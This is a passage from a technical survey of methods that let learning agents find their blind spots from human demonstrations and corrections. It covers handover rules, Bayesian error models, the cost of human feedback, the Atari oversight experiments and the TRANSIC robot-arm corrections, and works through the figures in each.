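Simulator data is easy to collect and demonstrations are not, so pooling the two would distort the relative frequency of human and agent blind spots. Suppose 20 percent of 10,000 simulator steps are labeled as human blind spots, and 30 percent of 500 demonstration steps are labeled as agent blind spots. The pooled data would have 2,000 labels for human blind spots and 150 for agent blind spots, a ratio of about 13 to 1 that results from the difference in the amount of data.

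Ramakrishnan and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the proportions within each source are realistic. The simulator contains safe situations and human blind spots. The demonstrations contain safe situations and agent blind spots. Write αₕ for the share of the real world where only the person has a blind spot, αₐ for the share where only the agent has one, and αₙ for the share where neither does. Then

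> αₕ / (αₕ + αₙ) = 0.2
>
> αₐ / (αₐ + αₙ) = 0.3
>
> αₕ + αₐ + αₙ = 1.

The first equation gives αₕ = 0.25αₙ, and the second gives αₐ ≈ 0.43αₙ. The three shares add up to about 1.68αₙ, which must equal 1, so αₙ is about 0.60, αₕ about 0.15 and αₐ about 0.26. In the real world, agent blind spots should be more common than human ones, although the pooled data suggested the reverse.

The system resamples its labels to match these shares and trains two random forests, one for the agent's blind spots and one for the person's. At each step, the person takes control if their predicted risk is lower than the agent's. Otherwise, the agent acts.

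The third equation leaves out situations that neither the agent nor the person can handle, and the paper says that the method doesn't cover them. The data can't reveal these situations because the agent handles everything in the simulator and the person demonstrates only where they are competent. If a tenth of real-world situations were beyond both of them, the two data sets would look the same as if none were, and the equations would give the same answer. The handover rule has no option to stop, so on a road with a truck and an ambulance side by side, it would still put either the agent or the person in charge.

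### Two games with a fallible partner

The group tested the method in a new version of Catcher and in a driving game. The "human" in both was a program that had learned its policy in the demonstration world, so the tests measure how well the method works when that program's training has gaps, but they don't show how people behave.

In this version of Catcher, fruits have a size and a color. The agent trained on red and blue fruits of a single size, so it ignores size. The program standing in for the human trained only on blue fruits, large and small. The agent's blind spots are large blue fruits, and the program's are small red ones. Neither has learned to handle large red fruits, but the paper doesn't list them as blind spots. In the driving game, the agent moves through traffic on a three-lane highway. Its blind spots are situations with an ambulance nearby, and the program's are situations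 with a truck nearby. The agent's inputs include the position of the nearest ambulance in each lane, so it can detect ambulances perfectly, but it never learned to use that information.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their system with the agent alone, the human program alone and a benchmark they call optimal handover, in which another learning agent trained in the real version of the game to decide who should act. They varied the agent's share of the blind spots. Throughout, their system did almost as well as the benchmark in both games, and much better than either partner alone. In the driving game, all rewards fell as the agent's share grew, partly because some situations had so many ambulances that no action was safe.

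To test the feature selection, the group added distractors by making the trees green in the driving simulator but red in the demonstrations and the real world. Without the selection step, the system treated red trees as a sign of agent blind spots. Because red trees were everywhere, it always gave the human program control and performed no better than that program alone. With the selection step, it learned to ignore the trees and reached the benchmark once it had enough demonstrations. This is good evidence against detecting blind spots by looking for anything unfamiliar, because the trees were the most conspicuous novelty and did not affect safety.

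In a further test, the simulated human chose wrong actions at random outside its blind spots. The system's reward declined as these errors became more frequent, but less than the rewards of the alternatives, because the system chose the agent over the human wherever both could act. It even did better than the optimal handover, which is not an upper limit here because it was trained with a partner that made no random errors.

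All of these tests suit the method because the blind spots don't overlap, the features separate them cleanly, and control passes instantly between the partners.

### Inferring what an actor cannot see

The Generative Error Model, presented in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), by contrast assumes an observer who already knows the true state of the world, the best action in every situation, and which of the actor's actions were errors. The actor may be a person or a trained agent. The observer must work out whether the errors come from a feature that the actor can't perceive or from what the paper calls execution noise, which includes carelessness, forgetting and lack of practice. The distinction matters because an extra sensor or a warning light can fix the first problem, while execution noise calls for training or reminders.

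The model describes how an error comes about. A list **b** of zeros and ones marks the features that are hidden from the actor. The actor fills in each hidden feature with an assumption, for example that an object of unknown color is green. This produces an imagined state *s*. With probability 1 − η, the actor takes the action that would be best if *s* were true, and otherwise acts at random. After seeing the actor take actions *aᵢ* in true states *sᵢ*, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

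> P(**b**, η | data) ∝ P(**b**) P(η) ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(*s* | what **b** leaves visible of *sᵢ*) P(*aᵢ* | *s*, η).

Blind spots can be distinguished from noise because noise affects all situations alike. Suppose an actor should approach green objects and avoid red ones, but approaches five of each. Noise here is the share of the time that the actor chooses between the two moves at random. A color-blind actor who assumes every object is green and has 10 percent noise approaches any object with probability 0.95. An actor who sees color but has 40 percent noise approaches a green object with probability 0.8 and a red one with probability 0.2. The ten moves together favor color blindness by more than 5,000 to 1. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the red objects, where the two explanations predict different behavior.

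The first experiment used this task on a 10-by-10 grid with one object. The state had three features: the horizontal distance to the object, the vertical distance to it, and its color. The actor was a reinforcement-learning agent that couldn't see color, assumed the object was green, and took a random action 10 percent of the time. After 100 data points, the model gave 70 percent probability to the correct answer, that the agent saw both distances but not the color. Three features allow eight possible answers, so chance would be 12.5 percent.

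The noise estimate was much worse. The most likely value came out at 40 percent, the highest the group allowed and four times the true one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a high noise level makes it easier for the model to account for the errors. But more noise also makes the agent's many correct actions less likely. If the agent had four moves and otherwise behaved as the model assumes, 100 data points should typically favor 10 percent over 40 by a factor of many thousands. So the agent probably differed from the model in some other way, for instance by choosing differently among equally good routes.

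Estimating the noise still helped, even though the estimate was wrong. When the group raised the true noise to 30 percent but fixed the model's value at 1 percent, the model added false blind spots to account for the random moves. When it estimated the noise instead, it identified the correct blind spot.

### Salt and sugar

Of this group's experiments described here, only the second used real people. Participants had two minutes to study a menu of three dishes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen, with a one-minute look at the menu after every five. The group made the salt and sugar impossible to tell apart. An error meant adding an ingredient that didn't belong in the dish or serving it with something missing.

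The study recorded 2,420 actions, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants. If every dish took seven ingredients and a serving step, each person would have contributed 200 actions, which implies about a dozen participants. There could have been more participants if the recipes were shorter.

About 24 percent of the actions were errors. Confusing salt and sugar accounted for 7.2 percentage points, and other mistakes for 16.8. The model had to find the two affected locations among 14 in the kitchen. The group limited it to answers with at most three locations hidden from the participant, which left 470 possible answers and about a 0.002 chance of guessing correctly. When applied to one participant at a time, the model was exactly right in about 30 percent of cases. An answer that included the salt but not the sugar counted as wrong, so the model may often have been close.

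A version with the noise fixed at 1 percent did very poorly, again because it counted slips as blind spots. A version with the noise fixed at 20 percent, near the true average, did about as well as the full model. The model also inferred what participants believed. For example, it inferred that they most likely mistook the salt for sugar.

The result shows that the method can find a planted blind spot even in behavior with more than twice as many unrelated mistakes as blind-spot mistakes. It is less clear how much the elaborate model contributes, because the group compared the method only with simpler versions of itself. Salt and sugar occupied two of the 14 locations but caused 30 percent of the errors, so simply counting errors by location might have found them too.

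More importantly, the observer in the kitchen knew the answers, because the recipes determined what counted as an error and the experimenters knew where the salt was. An agent looking for its own blind spots has neither advantage, because it can't perceive the true state. The model is better suited to checking prospective overseers. A developer could have them perform a task with known answers, find out what they tend to miss, and avoid relying on their demonstrations on those points. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest the reverse, in which a person who sees every feature of a simulation studies the weaknesses of an AI pilot that doesn't.

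### Mistakes that are not random

All three designs treat a slip as a random action that is equally likely in any situation. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people correct a robot while it learns, suggests that this is too simple. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which gave about 200,000 recorded steps. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its estimates of each action's value.

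When people took over, the robot's action was, on average, hardly worse than its actions at other times. Takeovers followed a stretch in which the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had declined. This fits Zhu and colleagues' assumption that overseers react to accumulated errors rather than to a single unacceptable action.

The people's corrections were also worse than both the reference policy's actions and full demonstrations by people. They often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, although both approaches succeeded roughly 70 to 80 percent of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to strategy, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Neither the person nor the robot is mistaken in such cases, but under the 2019 rule the disagreement would count against the person if no ignored feature was active.

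To test how well programs can stand in for human overseers, the researchers also ranked six learning algorithms by how well they did with people and with simulated overseers. A simulated overseer that stepped in when progress stalled gave the same ranking as people did. One that stepped in when the current action was poor, as the lenient overseer in Catcher does, matched the human ranking less closely. Because the comparison covered only six algorithms and the researchers had tuned the progress rule on data from people, the perfect agreement probably overstates how realistic that rule is.

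Correcting human mistakes before learning from them risks hiding the agent's blind spots. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents a method that tries to imitate what a person meant to show, by slightly changing some of the demonstrated actions so that one simple, consistent explanation fits them all. This is sensible when a tired operator nudges the joystick the wrong way. But suppose a driver pulls over for one white vehicle in ten, and the agent can't perceive what sets that vehicle apart. The agent's simplest explanation is that the driver meant to drive on and pulled over by mistake, so a method like this could remove the only evidence of the blind spot.

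A person may also fail to show something important without making a visible error. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or wasn't paying attention to it. In their model, a feature's influence on the demonstrations is the product of how much the person cares about it and how much they attend to it, so the influence disappears if either is zero. The first step of the 2019 method would discard such a feature as irrelevant.

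Features that a person controls carefully vary little from one demonstration to the next, so Merker and colleagues' system looks for relevant features that vary a lot. It then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations. In a user study with a robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot. The robot needs a list of candidate features at the start, which a language model can help draw up, and it can ask only about features on that list.

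## What demonstrations and corrections cost the people who give them

With a lenient overseer in Flappy Bird, the agent earned more and asked for help less often after corrections than after demonstrations. A program gave both kinds of feedback, so the comparison doesn't measure how much effort either would take a person. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that corrections can be demanding because somebody has to monitor the agent constantly, and they expect demonstrations to be easier to get because the overseer simply does the task. But they measure their budgets in labels, not minutes or effort. Each step uses one label, whether somebody watched it or performed it. Reviewing a demonstration adds no labels, although the overseer has to go back over every mismatch.

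Other research on human feedback has the same gap. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, noted that researchers had proposed many types of feedback but said little about how they compare or how to choose among them. Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers, write that applications of human feedback in reinforcement learning often disregard human factors. The measurements in this section come from related fields, mostly robot learning, and can only roughly indicate how much time and effort it would take to give blind-spot labels.

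### What user studies have measured

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compares four ways of teaching a machine, using data from 144 online workers. Each worker tried all four, half of them on a simulated moon landing and half on captions for photographs.

| Name in the study | What people did in the landing task | Nearest type in blind-spot detection |
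|---|---|---|
| Showing | Flew the craft with four keys | Demonstration |
| Categorizing | Gave a video of a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Judging a mismatch after a demonstration |
| Sorting | Picked the better of two videos | None |
| Evaluating | Marked the best part of a video with a slider | Correction, loosely |

In both tasks, people rated evaluating as the most mentally demanding and frustrating, and it took them the longest. In the landing task, they were more confident in their answers when showing or categorizing than when sorting or evaluating. They preferred showing most and evaluating least.

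A second measure of mental load gave different results from the ratings. A circle on the screen occasionally changed color, and participants had to press a key whenever it turned pink. Slow reactions suggest that the main task is taking up attention. By this measure, showing was more demanding than categorizing in the landing task, and evaluating was the least demanding of the four in the caption task. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on the hard questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle.

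The study groups corrections with evaluating, but its participants only marked part of a finished video, with no time pressure and no need to take over the controls. Its results therefore don't show that corrections are harder to give than demonstrations. Participants also answered only five questions of each kind, too few to show how tired somebody would be after an hour. The study measured their confidence, not whether their feedback would have taught the machine anything. Its clearest lesson for blind-spot detection is that judging a mismatch in a reviewed demonstration probably adds little effort, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was among the easiest kinds of feedback to give.

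Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, argue that corrections are less mentally demanding than whole demonstrations. A person who can't complete a task may still know what the agent should have done at a particular moment. Jiang and colleagues expect the difference to matter most when the person and the agent perceive and move differently, as when somebody steers a robot arm with a joystick.

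However, their labeler reviews short recordings of behavior shown by the system instead of supervising a running machine. In each recording, the labeler picks one step and supplies a better action, or changes nothing if every action was good. Jiang and colleagues agree with Ramakrishnan and colleagues that live intervention requires continuous attention. So the two groups disagree mostly because they are describing different jobs.

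Correcting the agent from a recording is easier than correcting it while it drives, but it removes the main safety benefit of correction, because the agent has already driven past the ambulance by the time anybody sees the recording. It would be safe to record a person driving while the agent only logs what it would have done, but that is a reviewed demonstration, and it covers only the situations the driver got into.

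The effort of giving demonstrations or corrections also depends on the equipment. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 university students demonstrated tasks to a robot arm by moving it by hand, through virtual reality, and with a six-axis controller called a spacemouse. They needed less practice to feel ready when they moved the arm by hand. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 people without robotics expertise tried two ways of correcting a robot arm and rated the workload. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that people trade off physical effort against precision when they correct a robot. Each study covers only one type of feedback, so none of them measures the effort of a correction relative to a demonstration.

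Corrections are also difficult because, unlike demonstrations, they have to start at a particular moment. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* (2025) used a separate error code in its user study for people who missed the moment when they wanted to start a correction.

### The hours spent watching

The best-known estimate of how much human time live correction takes is from Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*. They trained agents on three Atari games while a person watched every frame and blocked any action that would lead to a "catastrophe", which the researchers defined for each game. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over the blocking. The watching took two members of the team about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed so they could keep up.

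They calculate the time a person must spend as

> *C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*.

Here *t* is the time the person needs per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the classifier. In Pong, the agent was not allowed to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the classifier needed 120 examples, for a total of about 4.4 hours.

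The time was this short only because the agent was a beginner that kept making the same mistake. Once it had learned the rule, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was this competent from the start would take 110 days. These are 24-hour days, equal to about 330 eight-hour working days.

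An agent trained in a simulator is much closer to the competent agent than to the beginner. Suppose it acts ten times a second and meets an ambulance once in 100,000 steps, or about once every three hours. Collecting 120 corrections for ambulances would then take about 330 hours of watching, even if the overseer kept up at full speed. A blind-spot model may need fewer examples than the Pong classifier, because one accurate correction is enough to mark an observation. But the hours of watching still rise in proportion to the time between failures.

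Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take a break whenever the agent is far from danger, but they point out that the algorithm deciding when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. An agent with missing features would therefore need to know where its blind spots are before anybody had helped it find them. Slowing down the world is impossible on a real road, and in simulation it makes labeling take longer. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the 50,000 labels in some of the Catcher experiments would take 11 hours, compared with 83 minutes at ten steps a second.

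Their experiments also show how much harm a few labeling mistakes can do. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid being caught by a coyote, it found a way to die that the classifier didn't recognize. The researchers spent 20 minutes fixing wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, and after retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A budget that counts only labels would leave out the time spent correcting them.

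*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from real robots. In HIL-SERL, one of the methods tested, an operator corrects a robot arm while it learns by trial and error. The operator controlled the arm for an average of 54 percent of training steps across five tasks, from 39 percent for moving a ring to 77 percent for folding a towel. In the paper's own system, automatic helpers made most of the corrections, and the operator's share fell to 0.77 percent. Robots trained this way succeeded in 90 percent of attempts, compared with 84 percent for HIL-SERL.

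These percentages cover only the steps in which a person had control. The HIL-SERL operator also had to watch during the other 46 percent, and the automated system still needed a person available to take over for safety. The drop from 54 to 0.77 percent therefore does not mean that the hours of human attention fell seventyfold.

The helpers would also be hard to use for finding blind spots. One steers the arm back toward a path that worked before, and another follows a plan based on the estimated positions of objects. They can replace the operator because they perceive what the task requires. A helper with the same sensors and features as the driving agent would also drive past the ambulance, so it would not reveal that blind spot.

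Watching takes less effort when the overseer is less attentive, but the labels get worse. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a distracted overseer as one who responds only to critical errors or doesn't react at all. The worse labels lead to mistakes in the blind-spot model, which offset part of the benefit of the saved effort.

Research on automated cars has studied a related delay. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this work, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. An overseer who gives corrections gets no such request and has to notice the problem first. Takeover time is a better guide to how long people will take to answer the agent's questions later, once it has a blind-spot model and asks for help.

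### Letting the agent choose the type of feedback

If an agent knows how much each type of feedback demands of the person giving it, it can weigh that against what it expects to learn. Anand and Saisubramanian's method, adaptive feedback selection, does this to teach a robot which of its actions have harmful side effects. In each round, the robot chooses some situations to ask about and a type of feedback, then retrains a classifier on the answers.

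To choose the situations, the robot first groups states with similar features into clusters. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that side effects are correlated with features, as the blind-spot method assumes for blind spots. In the first round, every cluster gets an equal share of the questions. Later, a cluster gets more questions if the latest answers there contradicted what the robot had predicted beforehand, and every cluster gets at least one. The measure of contradiction is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

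> *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

where *p* comes from the labels and *q* from the robot's predictions. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart.

The robot then asks for the type of feedback *f* with the highest score. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero in the last term, the score is

> ψ(*f*) / [*V*(*f*) × *C*(*f*)] + √(log *t* / *n*(*f*)).

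In this formula, ψ(*f*) is the probability that the person responds to a request for type *f*, *C*(*f*) is the time or mental effort it takes, *t* is the round number, and *n*(*f*) is how often the robot has received this type so far. The square root gives a bonus to types that the robot has rarely tried.

*V*(*f*) measures the divergence between the labels and the robot's predictions after it has retrained on them. A type of feedback that teaches the robot well leaves a small divergence, and dividing by a small *V*(*f*) gives that type a high score. Anand and Saisubramanian call *V*(*f*) the information gain of the feedback type, but if it were a gain, dividing by it would favor the least informative feedback.

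In an invented example, people respond to 90 percent of requests for demonstrations and half of requests for corrections. Demonstrations cost 1 and leave a gap of 0.4, while corrections cost 3 and leave a gap of 0.1. Without the bonus, demonstrations score 0.9/(0.4 × 1) = 2.25 and corrections score 0.5/(0.1 × 3) ≈ 1.67. Corrections score lower, even though they leave a quarter of the gap, because they cost three times as much and people respond to fewer of the requests. In the tenth round, after eight demonstrations and one correction, the bonus is about 0.54 for demonstrations and 1.52 for corrections. Adding it brings the scores to about 2.8 for demonstrations and 3.2 for corrections, so the robot asks for a correction.

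The gap shows how well the robot has learned its labels, but the labels may be wrong. If the demonstrator avoids a harmless action, the robot learns to avoid it too. The gap then closes, and the demonstrations score well even though they taught the robot a mistake.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated worlds. In the first, a robot crosses a city and damages any grass it drives over. In the second, it may break vases, and in the third, it pushes a box that it should wrap before crossing hazardous ground. The fourth is the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars. They report that the side effects were similar to or milder than with the other methods they tried, at a range of budgets. The table gives the average cost of completing the task itself, where lower is better:

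| Robot | City | Vases | Box | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Knows all the penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,760 |
| Learns with a rival selection method | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 | 71,717 |
| Learns with adaptive selection | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,727 |

Being careful usually makes a task take longer, so the robot that knows nothing is quick in the first three worlds. In the vase world, the adaptive method's task cost was 16 percent higher than it would have been with full knowledge of the penalties. In the city, its task cost has a standard error of 13.7, which is too large to distinguish it from either of the first two robots. In Freeway, however, avoiding cars saves time because a car that hits the chicken knocks it back.

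The method extends *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, which Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein published in 2020. In that work, an agent also learns penalties from people, but from a single type of feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian criticize such earlier methods for asking about random states or states along the shortest path to the goal, which may not show the robot its side effects accurately. Their robot chooses which states to ask about and what type of feedback to request.

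Both papers address missing penalties rather than missing features. The city robot can detect grass and puddles but has no penalty for driving over them, even though people mind when it does. The driving agent, by contrast, cannot distinguish an ambulance from a big white car, so the two would fall into the same cluster and produce conflicting labels. The remaining gap might then never close, whatever type of feedback the agent used. The formula would lower the score of every type, although none could prevent the failure, and the agent might keep requesting feedback on the same vehicles. This pattern would at least hint that a feature is missing, but the method doesn't check for it.

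The costs are also assumptions. An expert sets ψ and *C* by hand, or the system learns them from the user beforehand. Programs simulated nearly all of the feedback in the tests, though Freeway used recordings of people playing and of where they looked. Anand and Saisubramanian treat the chance of a response as constant over time, so their simulation leaves out fatigue. They list user studies as future work.

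People can also help by changing the agent's environment. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) note that feedback is often expensive and instead have a person make small changes to the robot's surroundings. They also studied whether users were willing to do this. For ambulances, a comparable change might be adding a radio beacon that the car can detect, which would supply the missing feature.

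### When costlier labels pay for themselves

A developer pays for labels once but for the agent's questions as long as it runs. Expensive labels can therefore be worth buying if they lead to a model that asks less. Suppose the developer collects *N* labels, and that a correction label costs *r* times as much as a demonstration label. Let *d* be the reduction in the share of steps at which the agent asks, and *g* the cost of answering one question, measured in demonstration labels. The extra cost of corrections is *N*(*r* − 1), and each step saves *d* × *g*, so corrections break even after

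> *N*(*r* − 1) / (*d* × *g*)

steps. With 1,000 labels and corrections at three times the price, the extra cost is equal to 2,000 demonstration labels. In Flappy Bird, the agent asked at 14 percent of steps after lenient corrections and at 23 percent after demonstrations, which saves nine questions per 100 steps. If a question costs as much as one demonstration label, the corrections pay for themselves after 2,000/0.09, or about 22,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that is 37 minutes of operation.

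The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Steps to break even |
|---|---|
| No change | 22,000 |
| Corrections cost only 1.2 times as much | 2,200 |
| 50,000 labels instead of 1,000 | 1,100,000 |
| One question saved per 100 steps | 200,000 |
| A question costs as much as 50 demonstration labels | 440 |

Nobody has measured the price ratio of three. If the agent runs at normal speed, watching a minute of driving takes as long as demonstrating one, so in time alone the ratio is one. It would rise if the overseer had to slow the agent down, as in the Atari experiments, or found watching more tiring than driving. It would fall below one where demonstrating takes rare skill. A commuter who would be driving anyway provides demonstration labels with almost no extra effort. In that case the ratio has no useful meaning, and the extra burden of corrections is the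 overseer's time.

The time a person needs to answer a question is just as uncertain. At ten steps a second, a demonstration label takes a tenth of a second, and nobody can turn to the road, understand the situation and answer in that time. If answering takes five seconds, one question takes as long as 50 demonstration labels, and corrections break even in under a minute. But an agent that asks at 14 percent of steps would ask more than once a second on average. In practice, many of these questions would merge into longer stretches in which the person just drives. The total time would then depend on the number and length of these stretches, which the percentages don't show.

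The calculation also leaves out accidents. In Flappy Bird, this makes corrections look worse than they are, because the agent trained on corrections asked fewer questions and also earned a higher reward. In Catcher, the agent trained on corrections asked fewer questions but earned a lower reward, and it should have asked some of the questions it skipped.

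## Trials in which people correct real machines

The closest test so far of whether a real machine can learn from human corrections used a robot arm trained in a simulator. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, had people supervise the arm and take over when it went wrong, then trained it to predict both what they did and when they stepped in.

### A robot arm under supervision

The arm had to learn four skills to assemble a small table: pushing the tabletop into a corner so that it stayed put, grasping a table leg, inserting the leg into its hole, and screwing it in.

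Training in the simulator had two stages. First, one policy was trained by reinforcement learning, using information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact position of every object and the forces of contact. A second policy then learned to imitate 10,000 successful runs of the first for each task, using only what the real robot can measure. Its inputs were the positions of the arm's joints and gripper and a cloud of 768 points from five depth cameras. The points give the shape of the scene but not its color, and the robot has no sense of touch.

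On the real table, the robot paused after each action while a program prompted the operator to say whether to intervene. The operator answered on a keyboard and, if the answer was yes, steered the arm with a six-axis controller. Because every label was an explicit answer, the system didn't have to infer what it meant when the operator did nothing. The pauses also left little chance for corrections to arrive late. This procedure wouldn't work for a car on a highway, which can't stop after every action.

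The group left the simulation-trained policy as it was and trained a second network, called a residual policy, to predict the corrections. A correction here is the difference between the arm's joint positions before and after the operator moved it. The robot then acts on its own according to

> action = simulation-trained action + *g* × predicted correction,

where *g* is 1 or 0. A classifier called the gate sets *g* by predicting whether the operator would have stepped in. (The gripper only opens or closes, so a correction there reverses the command.)

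The table compares the result with the original policy and with Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), the best rival method. IWR retrains the policy itself and gives the corrections extra weight. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts on the real robot.

| Task | Supervised runs | Corrections | Original policy | IWR | TRANSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilize | 20 | 62 | 35% | 65% | 100% |
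| Reach and grasp | 100 | 434 | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Insert | 90 | 489 | 5% | 40% | 45% |
| Screw | 17 | 58 | 35% | 40% | 85% |
| Average | | | 34% | 46% | 81% |

A policy trained with the standard remedies, randomized simulation and altered training data, averaged 36 percent. So about a thousand corrections helped far more than adding variety to the simulator.

With 20 attempts per task, small differences mean little. Success at screwing rose from 85 to 95 percent when the group removed two of the five cameras, and by the same amount when they added noise to the corrections, though neither change should help. TRANSIC's lead over IWR at inserting is one successful attempt, but its leads on the other three tasks are too large to dismiss for that reason.

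These robots also failed often, so corrections were easy to collect. Operators intervened in about 20 percent of steps and made between 3 and 5.5 corrections per run on average. The trial therefore shows that people can fix frequent failures with a modest amount of work, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

### The gate as a blind-spot model

The gate has the main components of a blind-spot model. It takes the robot's own observation and the action that the simulation-trained policy proposes, and it outputs yes or no. Its training labels indicate whether a person corrected the robot.

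After a yes, the driving agent would ask a person for help, while the TRANSIC robot applies a correction it has learned. The group could have had the gate call the operator instead, which would have made the system an ask-for-help agent like the one in the games, but they did not test this.

Clouds of 768 points practically never recur, so a Dawid-Skene step has no repeated labels to combine, and the gate learns from each label separately. A classifier trained this way estimates how often a person would step in at observations like the current one. With the usual cutoff of one-half, it would miss a blind spot where the robot fails one time in ten, just as a majority vote does. A lower cutoff would catch more of these blind spots, but the robot would then also apply corrections the other nine times, when they aren't needed.

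The robot succeeded in 85 percent of screwing attempts with the gate and in 55 percent without it, when the residual policy alone set the size of each correction. Jiang, Wang and colleagues suspect the gate helps because about 80 percent of steps needed no correction. A network trained on all the steps learns to predict corrections close to zero, even where a large one is needed. With a gate, the residual policy can learn from the corrected steps alone.

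In a second test, a human operator, rather than the gate, decided when to apply the learned corrections. The average success rate was 82 percent, compared with 81 percent for the gate, a difference of one insertion attempt. This is good evidence that the gate's timing was adequate for these tasks.

The result is weaker evidence about how accurately the gate predicts interventions, and the paper gives no figure for that accuracy. A gate that fires too often may do no harm if the extra corrections are small. One that fires a step late may also do no harm, because the robot can often recover. Precision and recall would matter much more if the gate interrupted a person each time it fired.

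### Whether the robot could tell the situations apart

The argument for predicting errors instead of retraining is based on situations that look the same to the agent but require different actions. TRANSIC succeeds by changing the robot's behavior, but this contradicts the argument only if the robot faced such situations.

In a further set of tests, the group deliberately widened the gap between simulator and reality in five ways. TRANSIC succeeded in 77 percent of attempts on average, compared with 18 percent for IWR. The last column of the table is inferred from the list of the robot's inputs.

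| Change in the real world | Task | Could the robot's inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts in a quarter of the camera points, 60 percent of the time | Reach and grasp | Yes, the noise is in the points |
| Arm stops after 80 to 95 percent of each commanded movement | Insert | Yes, joint readings show where it stopped |
| Gripper fingers 9 cm shorter | Screw | Perhaps not |
| Rough tape on the tabletop | Stabilize | Not before the arm pushes it |
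| Light bulb in place of the table leg | Reach and grasp | Yes, from its shape |

The entry for the gripper is uncertain because the robot doesn't use its cameras to see its own fingers. The software replaces the measured points at the fingers with a computed model of them, placed according to the joint readings. If the group didn't update that model, the robot's observations showed fingers 9 cm longer than the real ones.

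The tape is the best example of a missing feature. Without color or touch, the robot gets practically the same observation from a smooth tabletop and a taped one until it starts to push. But every tabletop in that test had tape, so the robot never had to choose between two responses to the same observation. It could copy a better-informed teacher without harm because the same correction was right every time.

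The ambulance problem would arise if the robot met smooth and taped tabletops in random order. If the tabletops needed different pushes from the start, a learned correction would be wrong for some of them, and a robot that stopped to ask would do better. The five tests don't include such a mixture. They show that corrections can make up for a feature that is missing but constant. This is useful in practice because a particular robot's worn motor or short gripper is the same on every attempt.

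Inserting the leg may be a case where the missing feature did vary. The first simulated policy had contact forces among its inputs, but the real robot did not. A leg sliding into its hole and a leg jammed against the rim could look nearly the same in the point cloud. This task took the most corrections and still had the lowest success rate. Having a person decide when to apply the corrections barely helped, so the problem was probably the corrections themselves. The lack of touch would explain this, but so would the difficulty of locating a narrow hole with 768 points. Adding a force sensor would be a simple way to test whether touch was the problem.

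The results do support part of the case against retraining, though for a different reason. IWR retrained the original policy and often made it worse. At reaching and grasping, the original policy succeeded in 60 percent of attempts. IWR reached 65 percent with half of the corrections but fell to 40 percent with all of them, while TRANSIC rose steadily to 95 percent. Jiang, Wang and colleagues attribute IWR's decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Keeping the old policy and learning separately when to override it avoids this problem, even where no feature is missing.

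### Learning from drivers

Researchers have also trained failure predictors for cars, where mistakes are rarer and more serious. In an early example that used demonstrations, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to predict steering and speed from video of people driving in Switzerland. They then ran it on other recordings and marked a failure wherever its predicted steering or speed differed from the driver's by more than a threshold. A second network learned to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

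These labels mark action mismatches, and the threshold ignores small ones, as a lenient overseer would. The group divided about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts, one for each network and one for testing. The failure predictor needed its own part because a network makes fewer mistakes on the data it learned from than it will elsewhere.

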